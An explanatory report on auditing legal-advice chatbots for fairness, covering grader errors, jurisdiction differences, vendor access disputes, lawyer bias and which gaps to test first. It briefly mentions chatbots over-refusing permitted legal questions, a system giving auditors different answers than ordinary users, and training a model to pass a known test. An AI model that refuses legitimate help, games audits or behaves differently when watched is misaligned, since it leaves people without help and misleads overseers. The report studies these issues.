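The study covered only three judgments on one case, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Model graders have done much better on narrow questions. In the tests with simulated clients, where most scoring decisions concerned a specific fact or issue, they nearly always agreed with human experts. An auditor should therefore break a good answer into points that a grader can check one at a time. For the deposit dispute, the checklist might be:

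- Does the answer give the 30-day deadline and say that it has passed?
- Does it mention the right to claim double, and the exception for a landlord with a good reason?
- Does it explain how to go to small claims court?
- Does it avoid promising that the tenant will win?

Even a fairly accurate grader makes gaps look smaller. Suppose a chatbot mentions the double claim in 90% of its answers to Claire and 70% of its answers to Fatima, and the grader is wrong about one answer in ten. The grader would record the claim in 82% of Claire's answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 66% of Fatima's, so a gap of 20 points would appear as 16. Lawyers should mark a random sample of answers to measure the grader's errors, and the auditor should remove names from the answers first so that they cannot affect the grading.

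The answer format can also affect the result. Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical decisions in which asking a model to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did. A legal audit that relies on yes/no questions should therefore check some of its findings with full written answers.

### When the law itself differs

An auditor must not count it as bias when a chatbot leaves out the double claim for a tenant whose state has none.

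Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the user's location in every legal prompt. They combined 197 situations with 63 cities to make 5,000 prompts, and used only situations where the law does not depend on the user's race or gender. Each group therefore got the same questions in the same cities.

To compare places, the auditor should use the share of correct answers, marked against an answer key for each place, because the share of favourable answers depends on local law. An answer that leaves out the double claim would lose a point in Claire's state but not in Fatima's. Each key also needs a date, because a legislature can change a deadline between audits.

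This makes auditing many places expensive. An auditor who only wants to know whether answers differ can run paired tests within one place without an answer key. But checking whether tenants in one state get less accurate advice than tenants in another requires lawyers who know each state's law.

### Getting access to commercial tools

Anyone can use general-purpose chatbots, but outsiders may be unable to test legal research tools. Magesh and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024 when they studied such tools.

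The first version of the Stanford study covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product limited to guides, templates and checklists. It left out Thomson Reuters's main research tool, AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw Precision. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said they had asked for access three times without getting it, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

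Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI was built to decline questions outside its own material, and it refused 62% of the study's questions. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* says that the company pointed this out and provided access to the Westlaw tool after receiving an advance copy in the days before publication. Ho was describing the start of the project, so the two accounts are consistent.

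LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the researchers then tested the Westlaw tool and released new results.

| Product | Accurate answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 18% | About 17% |

Thomson Reuters was right that the first test understated how often its technology could answer correctly. But its main tool, the one in Westlaw, also hallucinated 33% of the time, nearly twice as often as the product the researchers had tested in its place. Before the new results came out, a law firm's head of knowledge services had asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's questions and got a correct answer. That was a fair criticism of the choice of product, but one question was not enough to estimate how often the tool made errors.

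LexisNexis also objected, saying that the researchers never contacted it, that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI after the tests, and that its own analysis found far fewer hallucinations. Outsiders could not check that lower figure. Part of the disagreement was about definitions. The company promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that links lead to real documents, while the researchers also counted as hallucinations real sources cited for claims they do not support. Magesh and colleagues point out that the vendors had published no evidence for their claims, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* adds that the vendors had not precisely defined hallucination either.

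A fairness audit needs even more access, because the auditor has to ask hundreds of matched questions and repeat them after every upgrade. A researcher with one borrowed account would struggle to do this by hand.

### Vendors, researchers and regulators as auditors

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Can test every version before release and knows what users ask | Chooses the test and decides what to publish |
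| Outside researchers | Can choose their own test and publish an unwelcome result | May lack access, money or the current version |
| Regulator | Can compel access if the law allows it | Needs legal powers and expert staff |

Vendors are in the best position to fix the problems they find. LexisNexis said its legal experts had rated hundreds of thousands of sample answers, far more than any academic team could. But a company that finds a gap between groups has little reason to announce it.

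Outside researchers have produced nearly all the public evidence on unfair legal answers, usually by testing models they could download or query cheaply. As a result, more is known about small open models than about the paid tools lawyers use. Ho argued that academics should not have to produce this evidence by themselves.

A regulator could require a vendor to open its product to auditors, but New York City's experience with hiring software shows that a legal duty achieves little without active checks. Access alone is not enough either. Biswas and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify what a company reports about its own system, and they cite research on how a company could give auditors different answers than it gives ordinary users. An auditor can make this harder by sending some questions through ordinary accounts at unannounced times.

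A vendor could run the full set of paired questions on each new version of its model, and an outside auditor could repeat a random part of the test with questions the vendor has never seen. The auditor would publish the method and some examples but keep the remaining questions secret, because the vendor could otherwise train its model to pass the test without making its other answers fairer.

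## How strong is the case for auditing now?

A full audit takes lawyers' time and can require thousands of answers, so the people who call for one have to show that the problem justifies the effort. Their argument rests on six premises, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Many people take legal problems to chatbots. | Surveys, though their estimates vary widely |
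| Some answers are unfair. | Tests, with large gaps between places and mostly small, unstable ones between demographic groups |
| The person affected cannot see it. | Mostly reasoning, since each user sees only their own answer |
| Legal losses are often irreversible. | Court cases about human advisers, and lawyers' predictions about chatbots |
| One model repeats the same fault across many users. | Mostly reasoning |
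| Present safeguards do not catch it. | Evidence about some safeguards |

Legal losses are sometimes irreversible, but the evidence doesn't show that they often are. Escher and colleagues describe immigrants who relied on unlicensed advisers and then missed deadlines for legal residency, were deported or faced criminal liability for false claims. An immigration lawyer in their study feared similar harm from chatbots because they had listed too few documents for a residency application, and officials might deny an incomplete one. But the advisers in those cases were human, and the lawyer was making a prediction. Many smaller losses can also be reversed. If Fatima learns about the double claim next month, she can probably still sue for it.

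The premise about repeated faults follows from companies distributing the same model to many people. A lawyer who misremembers the deposit deadline misleads only that lawyer's clients, while a model can mislead tenants across the state. Those tenants won't all get the same wrong answer, because a model's answers vary by chance and with the earlier conversation. But a shared model is also easier to correct than thousands of lawyers, because one repair reaches everyone who uses it, while a bar association would have to retrain the lawyers.

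If a model refers the user to a lawyer, the lawyer could catch an unfair answer. Escher and colleagues found that 61.5% of responses firmly recommended consulting a lawyer or legal aid organisation. Referrals of any kind were typically about 13 percentage points less common after the user's second message than after the first. They also do little for people who can't afford a lawyer or are turned away by legal aid.

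The argument also depends on someone acting on the results. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that companies can ignore audits when nobody holds them to account, while some audits that showed how a system broke the law led to improvements. The six premises therefore make a good case for regular testing, but a weaker one for a legal duty to audit, because that also depends on how companies would respond.

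### Who is asking for audits

Kearney and colleagues make the most direct request, calling for thorough assessments of bias before companies deploy language models and urging each organisation to build tests for its own application. This would leave the testing to the companies, so outsiders would still need a way to check the results.

Escher and colleagues want bar authorities and courts to act, which could mean using existing licensing and consumer protection law against the companies or setting standards for evaluating and certifying chatbots. They cite a 2025 white paper published by the National Center for State Courts as one of the existing proposals for certification or vetting. But a certificate would protect someone like Fatima only if the test behind it compared the answers that different users get.

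Strict enforcement of licensing rules could leave less to audit. Escher and colleagues argue that a chatbot that complied with those rules would never give legal advice. That would remove some opportunities for unfairness, but it would also remove much of the help people get from chatbots.

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, asked 20 legal experts, 12 of them attorneys, how a chatbot should respond to the public. In seven online workshops in August 2023, each expert chose a few realistic problems from a list and decided on the best type of response, from refusing to answer to recommending what to do. The experts generally preferred responses that gave information without a definite judgement. Some suggested that the chatbot ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does in a first meeting.

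Several experts worried that training data would skew answers towards majority groups and English speakers. But they also wanted chatbots to consider a user's age, immigration status and resources, since advice that assumes someone has money or can travel is useless to a person who doesn't and can't. An auditor therefore can't demand identical answers for everyone. The 25 considerations from the workshops could help an auditor decide which differences are legitimate.

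Cheong and colleagues did not measure bias or call for compulsory audits, so their work is more useful for deciding how to audit than for judging how urgent audits are. OpenAI funded the project, no clients took part, and lawyers have an interest in who may give legal advice.

### Lawyers are biased too

An unfair chatbot may still be fairer than the search for a lawyer. For *Getting a Lawyer While Black* (2020), Libgober emailed 96 criminal lawyers in California about the same drunk-driving case. Half of the emails came from "Darnell" or "Latoya Jackson" and half from "Brad" or "Laurie McCarthy". Lawyers answered 19% of the emails with Black-sounding names and 40% of those with White-sounding names. At these rates, Darnell or Latoya would have to email about five lawyers to get one reply, while Brad or Laurie would have to email two or three.

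The replies could also differ in quality. One lawyer explained to Brad how the law applied to his case and what he could still do. Another only asked Darnell who had referred him. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how common such differences are.

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that race had no significant effect in Libgober's second experiment, with 899 lawyers in Florida. Libgober then swapped the emails used in the two states. The gap reappeared among the original California lawyers (27.1% against 56.2%), but there was still no significant gap in Florida. Libgober attributes this to greater competition among lawyers in Florida, which makes them less able to turn clients away.

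The largest experiment covered more than 24,000 lawyers across the United States. Frankenreiter and Livermore (2023), in *Are Lawyers’ Case Selection Decisions Biased?*, found that lawyers were less likely to answer people with Black or Hispanic names who enquired about injury claims. Much of the difference came from a preference for White women. The researchers found the same overall result when they repeated their analysis on the half of the data they had set aside.

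These experiments mainly measured whether lawyers replied, while the chatbot tests measured the content of the answers, so the 21-point gap in California can't be compared directly with the gaps of about one point in some chatbot tests. But a chatbot replies to almost everyone, so it could well be the fairer first contact for a client whom lawyers ignore.

Bias among lawyers is a poor reason to leave chatbots untested. Researchers found that bias with a counterfactual test, using emails that differed only in the names. Libgober points out that it is hard to observe how much effort lawyers put into serving different clients. Chatbots are much easier to examine, because an auditor can ask the same question a thousand times and read every answer.

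For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no legal help at all. Georgetown Law describes AI as the one resource they can afford, and warns that policy based on weak evidence could hurt the most disadvantaged. But a chatbot can be better than nothing and still be unfair. Suppose 20% of tenants recover their deposits without help. With a chatbot, 60% of tenants like Claire recover theirs, but only 45% of tenants like Fatima do. Banning the chatbot would hurt both groups. If it were left unchanged, 15 of every 100 tenants like Fatima would lose a deposit that equally good answers would have recovered. An audit that led to better answers for these tenants would help them without making tenants like Claire worse off.

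### Small gaps and wrong answers

Sceptics can fairly argue that the measured gaps between demographic groups are too small or unstable to justify the expense of auditing. On yes/no legal questions, the gaps have often been around one percentage point, and some reversed when the model or the way of signalling race changed. An auditor could collect tens of thousands of answers to confirm a gap and then find that it reverses with a different set of names.

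This is a good reason not to start an audit with names. Tests have found much larger gaps between users under different countries' laws than between users with different names, and simulated clients who said little got worse advice than cooperative ones. An auditor with a small budget should test these differences first, using full written answers. The instability is also a reason to keep testing, because a good result for one model doesn't mean the next will do well.

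Others would make the answers accurate before worrying about fairness. A wrong deadline hurts Claire and Fatima alike, and current models still make many mistakes. Lawyers' time is also scarce. Hu and colleagues report that tests of legal reasoning depend heavily on marking criteria that experts write by hand, which makes large tests difficult. The time lawyers spend on fairness could instead go into finding errors that affect everyone.

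Much of the work of testing accuracy also helps test fairness. Suppose lawyers write an answer key for 300 deposit questions. Testing a model's accuracy takes 300 answers. Testing whether a name changes the accuracy takes 600, because each question is asked with two names, but the lawyers' key works for both names. If the questions already cover several states, comparing the states takes no extra answers. Accuracy may deserve most of the money, but developers can report it by group from the start so that the average doesn't hide errors that affect a minority.

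### Models that change within months

An audit can take so long that the model it describes is no longer available by the time anyone reads it. Escher and colleagues note that companies retire some models after a few months, and estimate that labelling their 26,910 chatbot responses by hand would have taken almost 31 weeks.

A language model labeled the responses instead, which made the labels less reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two human experts scored 0.78 with each other, while the model scored about 0.6 with each of them. An auditor could use quick automatic scoring to find possible problems and have lawyers check those answers.

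The slowest part of an audit is writing good questions and marking criteria, and auditors can reuse both. Escher and colleagues ran the same questions on models released over almost three years and found that newer ones give more legal advice. A certificate for one version of a chatbot soon goes out of date, but repeating the same test with each release can show whether the answers are getting fairer. Annual audits could miss a model that a company released and retired between them.

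The quickest way to run thousands of questions is through the interface (API) that companies provide for software developers. But research that Escher and colleagues cite found that API results don't reliably match those from the consumer chatbot, so auditors should repeat some of the questions in the chatbot itself.

### Would companies stop answering?

If companies faced penalties for unfair legal answers but not for refusing to answer, refusing would be the safe choice. People with lawyers would lose little, but people without them might lose their only adviser. Companies can make their models more cautious. In tests by Escher and colleagues, the share of responses containing legal advice ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1.

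Owens and colleagues found that 19.6% of the Reddit posts they studied described trouble with a chatbot's refusals or safety filters. The share rose from 5.9% in 2023 to 21.9% in 2025 and January 2026, but the 2023 figure represents only one of 17 posts. The increase is weak evidence that refusals have become more common, especially since Escher and colleagues found newer models more willing to advise.

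An audit can discourage refusals by counting them as unhelpful answers. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10 of 100 questions from tenants like Claire and 30 of 100 from tenants like Fatima, and answers the rest correctly. An auditor who ignored refusals would find perfect accuracy for both groups. An auditor who counted them would find 90 useful answers for the first group and 70 for the second.

A chatbot that refused everyone would show no gap between groups, so auditors should publish the number of useful answers each group receives as well as the difference. A company might still decide to stop answering legal questions. There is no direct evidence of how chatbot companies would respond to compulsory audits of legal advice, so it would be sensible to require only publication of the results at first, and see whether refusals increase before adding penalties.

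### What an audit of answers leaves out

Owens and colleagues object that checking accuracy misses how people come to trust the advice and act on it. They argue that users rely on the advice because it sounds like a lawyer's and reassures them. In one of the Reddit posts, a person facing eviction said that ChatGPT had wrongly treated their caregiver grants as income, but also kept reminding them to contact a law firm that works for free. An accuracy check would find the mistake about the grants but could easily miss the reminders, which may have mattered more.

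Their evidence for this explanation is limited. Most of the posts mentioned no checking, but that doesn't show what persuaded their writers to act. The experiments by Schneiders and colleagues offer some support, since people who knew the source of the advice were about as willing to act on ChatGPT's as on a lawyer's.

The objection is a reason to widen an audit. Suppose a chatbot tells Claire, "You are entitled to claim double", and tells Fatima, "Some tenants may be able to claim double." Both answers mention the claim, so both would pass a simple checklist, but Claire is more likely to write a letter claiming the money. An auditor could score how confident each answer sounds and whether it suggests a next step. A better test would give the two answers to similar people and compare what they decide to do.

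### Which gap to test first

Auditors can't test every legal problem, so they have to prioritize by the number of people affected and the size of their losses. The figures below are invented. Each column compares a disadvantaged group with others who ask the same kind of question, assuming that every user who gets a wrong answer loses the claim.

| | Rental deposit | Deadline for claiming asylum |
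|---|---|---|
| Users in the disadvantaged group | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers, other users | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, disadvantaged group | 10.5% | 30% |
| Additional people who lose their claim | 5,000 | 400 |
| Loss for each person | $1,200 | The chance to stay in the country |

The small gap harms more than twelve times as many people, and their losses total $6 million. Divided among the 400 asylum seekers, that would be $15,000 each. The asylum gap is therefore more serious if losing the chance to stay is worse than losing $15,000, as it surely is for someone who would face persecution at home.

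The asylum gap is also far easier to detect than the deposit gap. An auditor would need about 59 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of finding it, using the formula for comparing two separate groups of answers. The deposit gap would require about 58,000 per group, although matched pairs could reduce that number.

But an auditor who sampled real conversations at random would probably miss the asylum gap. Of 10,000 conversations sampled from the two disadvantaged groups, only about 20 would concern asylum. The auditor has to look for such questions deliberately, with help from lawyers who know which mistakes are hardest to undo.

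Lower stakes would reverse the order. If the 2,000 people had asked about $500 refunds instead of asylum, the same 20-point gap would cost them $200,000 in total, and the half-point gap in deposit advice would deserve attention first.
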